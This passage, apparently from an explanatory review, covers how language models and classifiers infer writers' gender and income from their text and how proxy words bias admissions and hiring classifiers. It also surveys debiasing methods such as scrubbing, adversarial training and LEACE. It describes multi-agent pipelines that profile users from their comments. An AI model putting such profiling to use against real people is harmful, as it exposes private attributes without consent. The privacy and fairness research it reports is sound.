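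The researchers also made income easier to predict by assigning it from job titles, because people who tweet about work make their jobs fairly easy to recognise.

Human readers show a similar pattern. In *Real Men Don't Say "Cute"* (Carpenter, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, 2017), people guessed facts about Twitter users from their tweets. They were right 76% of the time for gender and 46% for education. Random guessing would be right half the time for gender but only a third of the time for education, which had three levels. We can allow for this, as with the essays, by calculating what share of random guessing's errors people avoided. They avoided 52% for gender and 19% for education. Education is only a rough substitute for income, but the difference is too large to be a side effect of the extra option.

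### GPT-4 reads Reddit

Large language models changed the task because they can guess an attribute without training on labelled examples. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal attributes. They prompted each model to reason step by step and then list its three best guesses for each attribute. GPT-4 did best overall. Its first guess was right 97.8% of the time for sex and 62.5% for income, its lowest score of the eight.

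Much of the 35-point difference comes from the design of the test. The prompt gave GPT-4 two options for sex and five for income: none, under $30,000, $30,000 to $60,000, $60,000 to $150,000, and over $150,000. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time for sex and 20% for income. GPT-4 made 96% fewer errors than random guessing for sex and 53% fewer for income, so there is still a gap after accounting for the number of options.

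Even after the correction, the scoring is strict for income, because a guess in the neighbouring band counts as completely wrong. GPT-4 made many mistakes of this kind; for example, it tended to rank "Low" ahead of "No income". When the researchers accepted either of its first two guesses, its income accuracy rose to 87%. Two random guesses out of five would include the right answer 40% of the time, so the improvement is more than the benefit of an extra try.

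Under the bell-curve model, if the five income bands held equal numbers of people, a classifier's predictions would need a correlation of about 0.93 with income to pick the right band 62.5% of the time. The same classifier would be right about 88% of the time on a median split, which would shrink the gap between gender and income from 35 points to 10. The bands almost certainly didn't hold equal numbers, and a crowded band is easier to guess, so 88% is probably too high.

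The income score is also imprecise because it rests on only 40 people. GPT-4 placed 25 of them correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 76%. The sex score is more precise because it rests on 279 people, with about six errors.

### The people nobody could label

Staab and colleagues had only 40 incomes to score the models on. Reddit doesn't record what its users earn, so the researchers read the profiles themselves, wrote down whatever they could work out, and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. They scored the models only on labels with a certainty of at least 3, which left a sex for 54% of the 520 profiles and an income for 8%.

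Careful readers in the study, who could also see which forum each comment came from and search the web for the hardest cases, usually couldn't tell what a person earned. When they did write down an income, they gave it their highest certainty rating 30% of the time, compared with 58% for sex. GPT-4's 62.5% therefore describes only the small minority whose comments reveal their income, and the model would surely do worse on everyone else. This selection hides part of the gap between the two attributes, although the number of options exaggerates it.

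The choice of forums affects these figures too. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal facts, including AskMen, AskWomen and MakeupAddiction. A list weighted towards forums about salaries would have produced more income labels.

The labels also measure whether a guess agrees with a reader's judgment, not whether it is true. If a user pretended to be rich and fooled both the researchers and GPT-4, GPT-4's guess counted as correct.

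In the same paper, Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on gender using a dataset in which every writer had a label. They gave it tweets from the PAN 2018 competition, with 100 tweets per person and equal numbers of women and men. It classified 1,715 of 1,900 people correctly, or 90.2%. The best system in the competition had scored 82.2% after training on 3,000 labelled profiles, although on a different sample from the same collection. GPT-4's score is well below the 97.8% it reached on Reddit, as one would expect when the harder cases are included. Twitter and Reddit differ in other ways too, so selection may not explain the whole drop.

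### Invented people, newer models

The Reddit profiles were too sensitive to publish, so other teams couldn't test newer models on them. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public replacement called SynthPAI. It contains 7,823 comments from simulated forum discussions in which language models played 300 imaginary people, each with an age, sex, income and other attributes. Human judges asked to tell these comments from real ones were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

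GPT-4 scored 92.8% for sex and 66.7% for income on SynthPAI, a gap of 26 points compared with 35 on the Reddit test. The models that wrote SynthPAI's comments were instructed to strongly reflect their characters without stating the facts outright, whereas a real person may post for years without touching on money. This difference could affect the gap. The test is also somewhat circular, because one language model has to infer income from text that another generated to sound like a poor person's. Yukhymenko and colleagues kept only labels that a human reader could infer and that matched the character's profile, so SynthPAI, like the Reddit test, leaves out cases where a reader couldn't infer the answer.

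Its advantage is that different models can take exactly the same test. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) compares six of them, first with the single prompt from the Reddit study and then with a system of cooperating agents. One agent extracts personal details from a small batch of comments, another decides what to look for next, a third goes back to earlier material and a fourth checks and combines the findings. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

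| Model | Income, single prompt | Sex, single prompt | Income, agents | Sex, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 | 40.0 | 88.3 | 52.0 | 90.1 |
| Llama-3 | 46.7 | 82.0 | 50.0 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 51.1 | 76.6 | 71.1 | 85.6 |
| Claude-3 | 64.5 | 91.9 | 68.9 | 92.8 |
| GPT-4 | 66.7 | 92.8 | 75.6 | 93.7 |
| GPT-5 | 68.4 | 93.2 | 78.9 | 95.7 |

Every model did better on sex than on income with either method. The two weakest on income, Qwen-2 and Llama-3, had the widest gaps, at 48 and 35 points with the single prompt. For the others, the gap was between 25 and 27 points. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 narrowed the gap by only 1.3 points, even though GPT-5 came out after the dataset and its training data might have included some of it.

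The agents made a bigger difference. With GPT-5, they raised the score for income by 10.5 points and for sex by 2.5, which cut the gap to about 17 points. Sex had little room to improve, so the gap was bound to narrow somewhat. But the pattern also fits the idea that evidence of income is spread over many weak clues, since a system that works through the comments in small batches and keeps notes is less likely to miss one. The agents improved most on occupation, where GPT-5 went from 78.2% to 97.5%, and knowing someone's job helps in guessing their pay.

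The size of the gap depends on how we allow for the five income bands. GPT-5 with agents made 74% fewer errors than random guessing for income and 91% fewer for sex. Converting the income scores to a median split, again assuming equal bands, gives an accuracy of about 90% for GPT-4 and GPT-5 with the single prompt and 92% to 94% with agents. Income would then be only one to three points behind sex. The first correction understates performance on income because it ignores near misses, and the second overstates it because real bands are uneven. Asking the models whether each person earned more or less than the median would settle the matter cheaply.

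Small differences between studies deserve little weight. Yukhymenko and colleagues report 76% for GPT-4 across all eight attributes, but *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports only 70.6% for the newer GPT-4o and 67.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the same paper, Llama-2-13B, a much smaller and older model, scored 79.3% for gender and 51.3% for income on two sets of synthetic comments. That gap of 28 points is close to GPT-4's.

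### Following the clues to an income

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows which posts a model uses for each guess. GPT-4o turned each user's posts into a network of people, places, habits and other items, each linked to the post it came from. When the model guessed an attribute, it had to cite the items it had used.

For sex, the model mostly cited items directly about sex or gender. For income it also relied on indirect evidence such as financial habits. In one SynthPAI example it guessed that a user had a low income from remarks about budgeting, part-time work and being a student, though no single comment was enough on its own. When the researchers deleted the cited comments and rebuilt the network, the guess changed to "medium", but deleting the same number of random comments left it at "low".

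That is one example, and the person is invented. It fits the contrast in the admission essays, where several of the strongest gender words named the writer's sex and most of the income words pointed to something else. But deleting the cited comments caused some of the largest drops in accuracy for both income and sex, so both guesses can evidently depend on a few comments.

Khan and colleagues also tested real Reddit histories after removing comments in which users directly stated their age or sex. Their system guessed sex correctly 88.5% of the time, and the single-prompt method reached 93.8% even though it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for it. So GPT-4o could infer sex without an explicit statement. They couldn't run the same experiment for income because the labels came from tags that users attach to their names, which cover age and sex but not income.

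The main weakness of the recent evidence is that datasets of real writers have reliable gender labels but hardly ever include incomes, and the benchmark with the most usable income labels has no real writers.

### Guessing from advertisements

One dataset has real people with self-reported incomes, although they didn't write the text. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, studied 891 Australian Facebook users who had filled in a questionnaire and installed a browser plugin that recorded the advertisements they saw, about 435,000 in all. A model described each advertisement in words, and language models then guessed the users' attributes from those descriptions.

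On 100 short browsing sessions, the researchers compared the models with six people who looked at the original advertisements:

| Who guessed | Gender | Income (12 brackets) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| Six people, average | 73.7% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | 76.0% | 11.0% |

People and models could often tell women from men, but neither could consistently identify the right income bracket. GPT-5 chose the correct bracket 11 times out of 100, which is well within what chance could produce. Stronger models didn't narrow the gap here either, as GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by 16 points on gender but did slightly worse on income. A few minutes of advertisements may contain too little information about a person's income for even a better model to infer it.

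Longer histories helped only with gender. Given everything a user had seen over up to two years, Gemini 2.0 Flash reached about 75% on gender, or 76% when the prompt included some background on Australia. For income it reached 9.1%, slightly below the 9.25% from always choosing the most common bracket in the Australian census.

The census baseline makes the gender result look stronger than it is. Always guessing the larger gender in the census was right for only 36.5% of these users, so the other gender made up 63.5% of the sample. The 76.4% accuracy is 13 points higher than always guessing that gender would achieve, with about 35% fewer errors. This is still far better than the income result.

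Guessing the exact bracket out of twelve is hard, so Chen and colleagues also measured how many brackets the guesses were off by. The average was 2.73 for whole histories and 4.06 for random draws from the census, and they conclude that advertisements contain a coarse signal about income. But most of that improvement comes from avoiding extreme guesses. If incomes were spread evenly over the twelve brackets, a program that always chose the sixth would be off by only 3.0 on average without using the advertisements at all. Always choosing the most common census bracket was off by 3.07, so the signal may be real, but it improves the guesses by only about a third of a bracket.

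Advertisements are also unusual evidence about a person, because Facebook's system chooses them, partly from what it has learned about the user. The experiment therefore tests what those choices reveal. If the system tailors advertisements to gender more closely than to income, the gap could come from advertising practice and be weak evidence about people's own language.

### When the subject changes

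Gender isn't always much easier to infer than other traits. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on more than a million Reddit comments to infer gender, age group, whether the writer was American, and four personality traits. They compared each classifier's macro-F1 score with the score from always guessing the larger group. The average gain was highest for gender (0.254), but it was almost as high for being American (0.248) and being under 25 (0.242).

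Those gains are modest. When two groups are the same size, always guessing one of them gives a macro-F1 of about 0.33, so a gain of 0.254 means a score of about 0.59, compared with about 0.50 for a coin toss. The averages also cover only the combinations of forum and trait that had looked most promising in earlier runs. A single comment usually seems to carry little information about the writer's gender. GPT-4's scores above 90% were based on multiple posts by each person, about 11 comments on average in the Reddit study and 100 tweets in the PAN test.

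How easily traits could be inferred depended on the forum, in ways that were hard to predict. Gender wasn't especially easy to infer in forums about feminism, perhaps because women and men discuss the same things there. It was also hard to infer in forums for Canada and for one personality type. Some of the best results across all traits came from forums about money, where people describe their careers and plans and may write something like "I'm a single male". Agarwalla and Sayer didn't include income, but one would expect it to be easiest to infer in these forums.

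Koppel and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on one kind of writing works on another, which varying the forum doesn't do. Between fiction and non-fiction, the advantage for gender vanished almost completely. A classifier trained on admission essays would face the same problem with work emails, where "softball" and "ballet" are rare. This may be less of a problem for large language models, because they learn from many kinds of writing. GPT-4 scored 90.2% on the PAN tweets without any training on that collection. But the model still needs clues in the text, and a change of subject can remove those for any reader.

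### When the text gives the answer

Income can be easier to infer than gender when a writer states it. A woman asking for mortgage advice may give her salary to the nearest thousand without mentioning her gender. Yukhymenko and colleagues note that real Reddit users sometimes put their location, age and income in a single post, which they deliberately avoided in SynthPAI. In the Reddit study, the researchers rated 10 of the 53 incomes they had found (19%) as very easy to work out, compared with 48 of 311 (15%) for sex. Among people who revealed each attribute, plain statements were therefore about equally common.

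Staab and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could predict income from facts about a person instead of anything the person had written. They used census records for 1,000 foreign-born New Yorkers. Given each person's job, area, marital status, citizenship and sex, GPT-4 predicted income almost as well as a classifier trained on roughly 100,000 such records. So GPT-4 can relate facts like these to income, but ordinary comments usually don't include enough of them.

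This works best for the writer's own pay. To infer household income from the admission essays, it would help to know both parents' jobs, and an applicant who writes about only one parent leaves out part of that information.

### Writing with AI help

All these tests depend on people choosing their own words, which they do less and less. In 2024, Alvero, Lee and colleagues found that AI-written admission essays resembled those of better-off men. If a girl from a poor family submitted such an essay unchanged, a classifier trained on older essays might well get both her gender and her family's income wrong.

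When a chatbot polishes a draft instead of writing one, the essay keeps its original topic, such as softball. Polishing is more likely to change the grammar, punctuation and small words, which carry some of the evidence about both gender and household income.

Two studies measured the effect of polishing by having language models rewrite texts whose writers' traits were known. *Secret Keepers* (2024) found that 31% of its gender classifiers predicted less well after the rewriting. The effect depended on which model did the rewriting and, to a small extent, on the instruction it received. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) also tested several traits and found the largest effect on age group, where the average F1 fell from an already low 0.351 to 0.260.

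Neither study included income, so they don't show whether AI help widens or narrows the gap. It could widen the gap, because a rewrite should keep clues to gender such as "softball" and "daughter" but may give everyone the commas and long words that went with higher incomes in the University of California essays. However, a rewrite should also keep words like "rent" and "undocumented", and topics predicted income better than style did in those essays. AI use could itself become a clue to income if richer applicants use it more or use it differently.

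A method used by Alvero and colleagues could answer this question. In their 2025 paper, they trained a model on human admission essays to predict grades, parents' education and whether the applicant went to a public or private school. They then applied it to essays by four language models to see which applicants' writing they resembled. Researchers could instead train a model to predict gender and household income, then test it on each applicant's own draft and an AI-polished version. The drop in accuracy between the two would show how much information about gender and about income the polishing had removed.

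## How do these words affect a classifier that was never given gender or income?

A classifier can score women differently from men, or rich applicants differently from poor ones, even if its data includes neither gender nor income. This happens when past outcomes differ between the groups and one group uses certain words more than the other. Those words help predict the outcomes, so training gives them weights, which the classifier applies to every new applicant.

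### How a phrase gets its weight

Suppose a university trains a classifier on its past admission decisions. The university's readers admitted 40% of men from families above the median income and 20% of everyone else, and they ignored scouting. The four groups in the table are the same size, and all the numbers are invented.

| Group | Mention "Eagle Scout" | Admitted in the past | Average chance the classifier predicts |
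|---|---|---|---|
| Men, above-median income | 7% | 40% | 25.5% |
| Men, below-median income | 1% | 20% | 24.9% |
| Women, above-median income | 0.6% | 20% | 24.8% |
| Women, below-median income | 0.1% | 20% | 24.8% |

Men are about 11 times as likely as women to mention the award, and richer applicants about 7 times as likely as poorer ones, close to the real ratios for "eagle". About 80% of the applicants who mention it are well-off men. The readers therefore admitted 36.1% of the applicants who used the phrase and 24.8% of those who didn't. A logistic regression that had only this phrase to go on would give it a weight of

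ln(0.361/0.639) − ln(0.248/0.752) = 0.54

The classifier now predicts a 36.1% chance of admission for anyone who mentions Eagle Scout. A woman writing about her brother's award gets this higher score, while a well-off man who never joined the scouts doesn't. On average, the phrase puts men 0.4 percentage points ahead of women and richer applicants 0.4 points ahead of poorer ones.

The readers' own decisions differed by 10 points in both comparisons. This one phrase reproduces only about 4% of each gap because its coverage is so low. But a real classifier uses thousands of words, and "chess", "rowing" and "switzerland" could each add a little.

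The phrase could get a positive weight because readers were biased, but it would also get one if they had admired the award itself, or if scouts had better grades and the classifier wasn't given grades. We can't tell from the weight alone which of these happened.

### Association and influence

As the example of the bank and its postal codes showed, leakage alone isn't proxy use. Datta and colleagues look for a calculation inside the program whose result is associated with the attribute and also influences the output. They measure the association as

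association = 1 − [H(*X* | *Z*) + H(*Z* | *X*)] / H(*X*, *Z*)

Here *X* is the result of the calculation, *Z* is the attribute, and H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier. The bar means "given". The association is 0 if *X* and *Z* are independent and 1 if each predicts the other perfectly. Influence is the probability that the output changes when *X* is replaced with its value for another randomly chosen person and everything else stays the same.

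In the invented example, mentioning Eagle Scout has an association with gender of only 0.012. Its influence can't exceed 0.043, because two randomly chosen applicants differ on whether they mention the award just 4.3% of the time. The phrase is too rare to be a strong proxy on this scale.

Datta and colleagues look inside the program because its outputs can hide proxy use. A bank could make loan offers in white areas and hide this by also making offers to people elsewhere who are unlikely to accept. Its offers might then show no association with race, even though a step in the program still depends on race. A companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), describes the aim as making systems "simulate ignorance" of the attribute. For example, a shop may be able to infer from purchases that a customer is pregnant, but its advertising program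 must not act on that.

The researchers tested the method on census data for about 48,000 people. They removed gender from the data and trained a decision tree to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, as a bank might do before granting a loan. The tree's first split used relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife". The repair procedure replaced part of the tree with a constant, which lowered both the association and the influence of the remaining steps.

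This method is much better suited to finding one strong proxy than many weak ones. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss many separate expressions that have little influence individually but a lot together. For a model that adds up word weights, the method can test groups of words as if they were one proxy, but the number of possible groups doubles with each added word. Twenty words form more than a million groups. Proxies for income would be harder to detect than proxies for gender if the clues to income really are more widely spread.

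### When a proxy is also evidence

Not every proxy use is unfair, and Datta and colleagues leave it to people to decide which uses are. In one of their tests, on 125 Japanese credit applications, a decision tree first split the applicants by whether they were jobless. Joblessness was associated with gender, but a lender could defend using it because it bears on whether someone can repay.

A university could defend considering "Eagle Scout" in much the same way. The rank takes years of work, and an admissions office may reasonably want students who finish what they start. Ignoring it would also penalise the boys who earned it, including those from poor families. Nearly every achievement is easier for some people than others, so a rule against all such evidence would leave little to judge applicants by.

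The objection is that the award measures opportunity as well as effort, since no girl in the essay study could have earned it. A girl who worked evenings to help pay the rent may have been just as persistent, but a classifier trained on past decisions could give "rent" a negative weight.

Part of this disagreement is a factual question about whether the phrase still predicts the outcome among applicants of the same gender and similar income. It doesn't in the invented example, where readers admitted 40% of well-off men whether or not they mentioned scouting, so the defence fails there. The defence would be much stronger if scouts were more likely to graduate than otherwise similar students, though the unequal access would remain.

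The answer also depends on what the classifier learns to predict. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* trained language models to reproduce human marks rather than past admission decisions. Research assistants and admissions officers had marked 3,131 essays for seven qualities, such as leadership. The models reproduced these marks successfully across demographic groups, and in a national sample of 309,594 applicants their scores helped to predict who graduated within six years. That is encouraging because it links the scores to an outcome other than past admission. But the models would also agree with the markers across groups if the markers favoured certain activities and the models copied that preference.

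### "Women's" on a CV

In the best-known case of a penalised word, Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after it marked down CVs containing "women's", according to The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem* (2026). Cross's *AI Bias Against Women Scales Existing Inequalities* (2026) attributes the problem to training on a decade of hiring data dominated by men.

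The word "women's" is a clear example of segregation vocabulary. The captain of a women's rugby team is likely to use it when naming the team, while the captain of the men's team can often just write "rugby". The case is good evidence that the mechanism can occur in practice, but both accounts are second-hand and Amazon hasn't published the tool's weights, so it's hard to say how much the word hurt an applicant.

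### Surgeons and nurses

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect using 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. The researchers hid the sentence naming each person's occupation and trained classifiers to infer it from the rest of the biography. A recruiter might use such a program to search the web for candidates. The researchers took each person's gender from the pronouns in the biography.

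"Bias in Bios" compared true positive rates (recall) for women and men in each occupation. A classifier based on single words recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it correctly identified, so a recruiter relying on it would see an even more male profession than the real one. Across occupations, the smaller the share of women, the worse the classifier did at recognising them compared with men, with a correlation of 0.85.

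The training labels were the occupations stated in the biographies, so they did not come from a prejudiced reader. The gender imbalance in those occupations was enough to bias the classifier. If most surgeons are men, words that men use become evidence for "surgeon".

To isolate the effect of names and pronouns, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, swapped words like "he" and "she", and ran the classifiers again. The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of the biographies with the single-word classifier, 12.2% with one that averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers representing each word's meaning), and 4.6% with a neural network. These changes show the influence of the swapped words directly, because the rest of the biography stayed the same. They don't show what the classifiers would predict if the person had been of the other gender, since that person might have written a different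 biography.

### Agnostics, atheists and "boyfriend"

Cutler and Kulis (2018), in *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses*, found that gendered words affected a classifier meant to tell agnostics from atheists. "Boyfriend" counted most towards "agnostic", and "hubby" was also high on the list, while "wifey" counted towards "atheist".

Women made up 50.3% of the agnostics in the data and 33.5% of the atheists, so words used by women were useful evidence that a writer was agnostic rather than atheist. Relying on those words made the classifier less accurate for people who didn't fit the pattern. It recognised 58 of the 86 male atheists in the test data (67%) but only 16 of the 50 female atheists (32%).

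They corrected for this by adding each person's gender as a feature during training, coded −1 for men and 1 for women. When testing, they set it to 0, meaning unknown, for everyone. The gender feature is meant to account for the part of the pattern that is due to gender, so that "boyfriend" no longer serves as a proxy for it. The remaining weights should reflect differences between agnostics and atheists of the same gender.

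| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Male atheists recognised | 58 of 86 (67%) | 55 of 86 (64%) |
| Female atheists recognised | 16 of 50 (32%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| Overall accuracy | 62.8% | 63.8% |

"Boyfriend" and "wifey" dropped out of the 55 strongest words, and accuracy didn't fall. But the improvement for women amounts to three people, which could easily be chance. A gap of 26 points also remained. The change in the word list is better evidence that the method did what Cutler and Kulis intended.

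The same correction would remove the weight of "Eagle Scout" in the invented example if the university added gender, income and their combination during training. With real applicants, it would probably work less well for income. If some students misreport their family's income, the reported figure can account for only part of the pattern, and words such as "rent" would keep some of their weight as stand-ins for the rest. The university would also have to collect the information it wants the classifier to ignore.

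### When a university removes protected attributes

Essays might reveal enough to stand in for gender and race after a university deletes those fields. *Augmenting Holistic Review in University Admission using Natural Language Processing* (Lee, Thymes and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 14,915 applications to a selective American university. The researchers trained models to predict the university's decisions from the application form, with and without 13 features about gender and race, and with different sets of texts. For each model, they then looked at the top-ranked tenth of test applicants, about 300 people.

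| Information given to the model | AUC | Women in the top tenth | Underrepresented minorities in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form with gender and race | 0.884 | 46.8% | 64.2% |
| Form without gender and race | 0.809 | 45.8% | 16.1% |
| The same, plus personal essay | 0.804 | 41.8% | 16.7% |
| The same, plus the university's own essay questions | 0.829 | 41.5% | 20.7% |
| The same, plus teachers' letters | 0.796 | 57.5% | 14.7% |
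| The same, plus all texts | 0.821 | 48.1% | 21.4% |

Removing the protected attributes lowered the share of minority applicants in the top tenth by 48 percentage points, and all the texts together recovered only 5 of those points, so they did not replace race. The university's own questions, one of which invited applicants to write about their identity, helped most with predicting decisions but still left most of the gap.

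The results for gender were different. Deleting the protected attributes hardly changed the share of women, but adding teachers' letters raised it to 57.5%, well above its level when the model had gender itself. A proxy can evidently create a new pattern instead of restoring the old one. Lee and colleagues suspect that the proxy here is pronouns, because a teacher who writes "she" states the student's gender.

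This result limits how far we can generalise from leakage, because a text may reveal an attribute and still be a poor substitute for it in a particular decision. But Lee and colleagues represented the texts by word counts and 20 topics and used an untuned standard method, so a stronger model might find more. They also report results only by gender and minority status, so we don't know whether the essays would bring family income back into a decision.

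### Recent screening systems

Language models now do some of this work without any training on an employer's past decisions. In a 2024 University of Washington study described by The AI Downside, leading models favored names associated with white people 85% of the time. A name is a much more direct clue than an ordinary word, so the study doesn't show how such a model would treat "softball".

In 2026, courts were considering claims against Workday, a large supplier of personnel software. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) describes a plaintiff who says the company's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. The lawsuit alleges discrimination against older, minority and disabled applicants (The Spokesman-Review, *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, 2026). These allegations don't identify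 particular words as the cause.

The evidence is firmer for pymetrics, a hiring platform that gives applicants assessments. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reports on a Stanford-led study of the platform's recommendations. About 29,000 more applications from Asian job seekers would have advanced if their success rate had matched that of the most successful racial group for each position. Earlier audits missed this because they combined the results for different jobs. The study is about assessments and race, but combining results could also hide the effects of words. If "scouting" raises an applicant's score in one employer's model and lowers it in another's, the average effect could be close to zero even though the word affects applicants to both employers.

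### Deleting the words

When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and eleven gendered words, such as "she", "his" and "mrs", from every biography, the gender gaps became smaller and overall accuracy stayed about the same. But some occupations still had large gaps. The gaps also still correlated with the share of women in each occupation, though for the single-word classifier the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.74.

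The scrubbed biographies also still contained clues to gender. The researchers trained new classifiers to infer gender from them, using equal numbers of women and men in each of 21 occupations so that occupation alone couldn't predict gender. The classifier that used single words was correct 65.5% of the time, and the neural network was correct 68.2% of the time.

"Women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" were the most useful words for inferring gender. The occupation classifier's attention to "women" also increased after the pronouns were removed, which suggests that the word partly replaced them. Attention is the weight the network gives a word when it combines the words into a prediction. A heavily weighted word may still leave the prediction unchanged, so attention isn't quite the same as influence.

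Someone could delete those five words too, but many weaker ones would remain. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted every word's correlation with gender and concluded that removing all the correlated words wasn't feasible. In *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020) studied English tweets that other researchers had collected to train hate-speech detectors, and estimated each user's gender from a profile photograph. One of the ten best words for inferring gender was "the", which pointed to men, and deleting it from every text would leave the rest of little use.

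Another of the ten words was "rent", which pointed to women. In the admission essays, "rent" was one of the strongest signs of low income. A list made for one collection may therefore be wrong for another, even when the same word is on both lists.

It is hard to know where to start a list of words to remove for income, because no small set of words exists to mark it the way pronouns and titles mark gender. Removing "rent" leaves "bills", and removing both leaves the longer words and extra commas that were associated with higher incomes in the University of California essays. Deleting words also removes content that applicants want a reader to see. An essay about captaining a softball team makes little sense without the sport.

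Deleting a word from the training texts doesn't make a model ignore it. De-Arteaga and colleagues took a neural network they had trained on scrubbed biographies and ran it on unscrubbed ones. It gave a lot of weight to "she", a word that was absent from its training biographies. The network started from word embeddings learned from other texts, which already placed "she" close to other words associated with women. A company that scrubs its training data therefore has to scrub every new application too.

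### Training against an adversary

Another approach leaves the words alone and tries to remove the attribute from the model's internal representation of the text. In adversarial training, one part of a network converts the text into numbers, a second part uses these for the main task, and a third, the adversary, tries to infer the protected attribute from them. The first part learns to help the main task and hinder the adversary:

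minimise (error on the main task − λ × error of the adversary)

The number λ sets the weight placed on hindering the adversary. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the attribute seems to be gone.

Elazar and Goldberg found that a network can still reveal gender when its adversary can no longer infer it. They used the task described earlier, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, where gender could be inferred with 60.1% accuracy before adversarial training. Afterward, the adversary was right about half the time, as intended. But when they froze the network and trained a new classifier on the same numbers, it inferred gender with 58.5% accuracy. The new classifier had the same design as the adversary and learned from the same tweets. Adversarial training had removed less than a fifth of the leakage above chance, while accuracy on the main task fell from 77.5% to 75.6%.

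Adversarial training worked better for race, where leakage in a task about positive and negative emotion fell from 64.5% to 56.0%. Some leakage probably remained because the network had learned to fool only the particular adversary it was trained against. Larger adversaries, a higher λ and several adversaries at once each reduced leakage somewhat, but none removed the information completely.

Less leakage doesn't always mean fairer decisions. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) compared adversarial training with the projection method described in the next section. After projection, a classifier could recover the protected attribute from the representation 66.6% of the time, compared with 84.3% after adversarial training. But projection left a larger gap in true positive rates between the groups, at 25.1 points compared with 13.0.

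### Erasing a direction

Projection methods are more transparent, because they specify exactly what they remove. They treat the representation of a text as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A linear classifier infers gender by measuring how far the point lies along one direction in this space, so removing that direction makes the classifier useless. If *x* is the point and *w* the direction, the new point is

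*x*′ = *x* − [(*w* · *x*) / (*w* · *w*)] *w*

For example, with *x* = (3, 1) and *w* = (1, 1), the fraction is 4/2 = 2, so the new point is (1, −1). The two numbers in every text's new point add up to zero, so a classifier that relies on their sum can't tell the texts apart.

After one direction is removed, another may still reveal gender. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore use iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a new linear classifier and removes its direction until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the larger group. They tested it on embeddings of words associated with women or men. A linear classifier separated the two sets perfectly at first but was right only 49.3% of the time after 35 rounds. A small neural network, which can use curved boundaries, was still right 85.0% of the time, because INLP is designed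 to block only linear classifiers.

Each round of INLP also removes information that might have been useful. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection protects against linear classifiers about as well as many rounds of INLP and changes the rest of the space less.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at identifying the group if and only if every group has the same average representation. A formula gives the smallest change that makes the averages equal, so there is no need to train one classifier after another. For two groups, the change removes just one direction. The guarantee holds for the texts used to calculate the change, but only approximately for new ones.

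The researchers tried LEACE on the *Bias in Bios* data, using representations from BERT, a language model. The typical gender gap in true positive rates fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, and accuracy at inferring occupations fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. When they retrained the occupation classifier on the altered representations, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 15.8 points. This reversed nearly two thirds of the improvement, although gender was still linearly erased.

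A result in He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, helps to explain how that can happen. Suppose 30% of the men in a dataset are surgeons and 10% of the women. Suppose also that surgeons have the average representation *m*₁ and other people *m*₀, regardless of gender. The men's overall average is then 0.3*m*₁ + 0.7*m*₀ and the women's is 0.1*m*₁ + 0.9*m*₀. The difference is

0.2 × (*m*₁ − *m*₀)

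An eraser that equalises men and women overall but keeps some information about who is a surgeon must leave gender differences among the surgeons, the non-surgeons, or both. To remove those differences as well, it would have to make surgeons and non-surgeons identical on average, which would leave a linear classifier no way of finding surgeons. He and colleagues prove this for any yes-or-no task associated with a two-group attribute.

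Their experiments used photographs of faces and chest X-rays, so the size of the effect in text is unknown, but the proof applies to any set of numbers. They also offer a version of LEACE that removes differences only among people with the same answer to the main task. This version preserves more useful information but leaves whatever can be inferred from the answer itself. For example, someone identified as a surgeon would still be more likely to be a man.

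Erasure may handle misreported incomes better than expected. LEACE can erase an amount, such as income, as well as a two-group label, by removing the directions that vary with it. If students' errors are unrelated to what they write, reported and true incomes vary with the text in the same way, so erasing reported income should also erase true income. Erasure would work less well if students who overestimate their family's income also write like people from richer families. In either case, LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictions.

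### Anonymising the text

Someone who can't change the model can still change the text before it reaches the model. Staab and colleagues ran the Reddit comments in their study through a commercial Microsoft anonymiser, which replaced places, people, organisations, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money with asterisks. GPT-4 then guessed the users' location, age, occupation, place of birth and income. The researchers had already rated how hard each fact was for a person to work out.

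| Difficulty for a person | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
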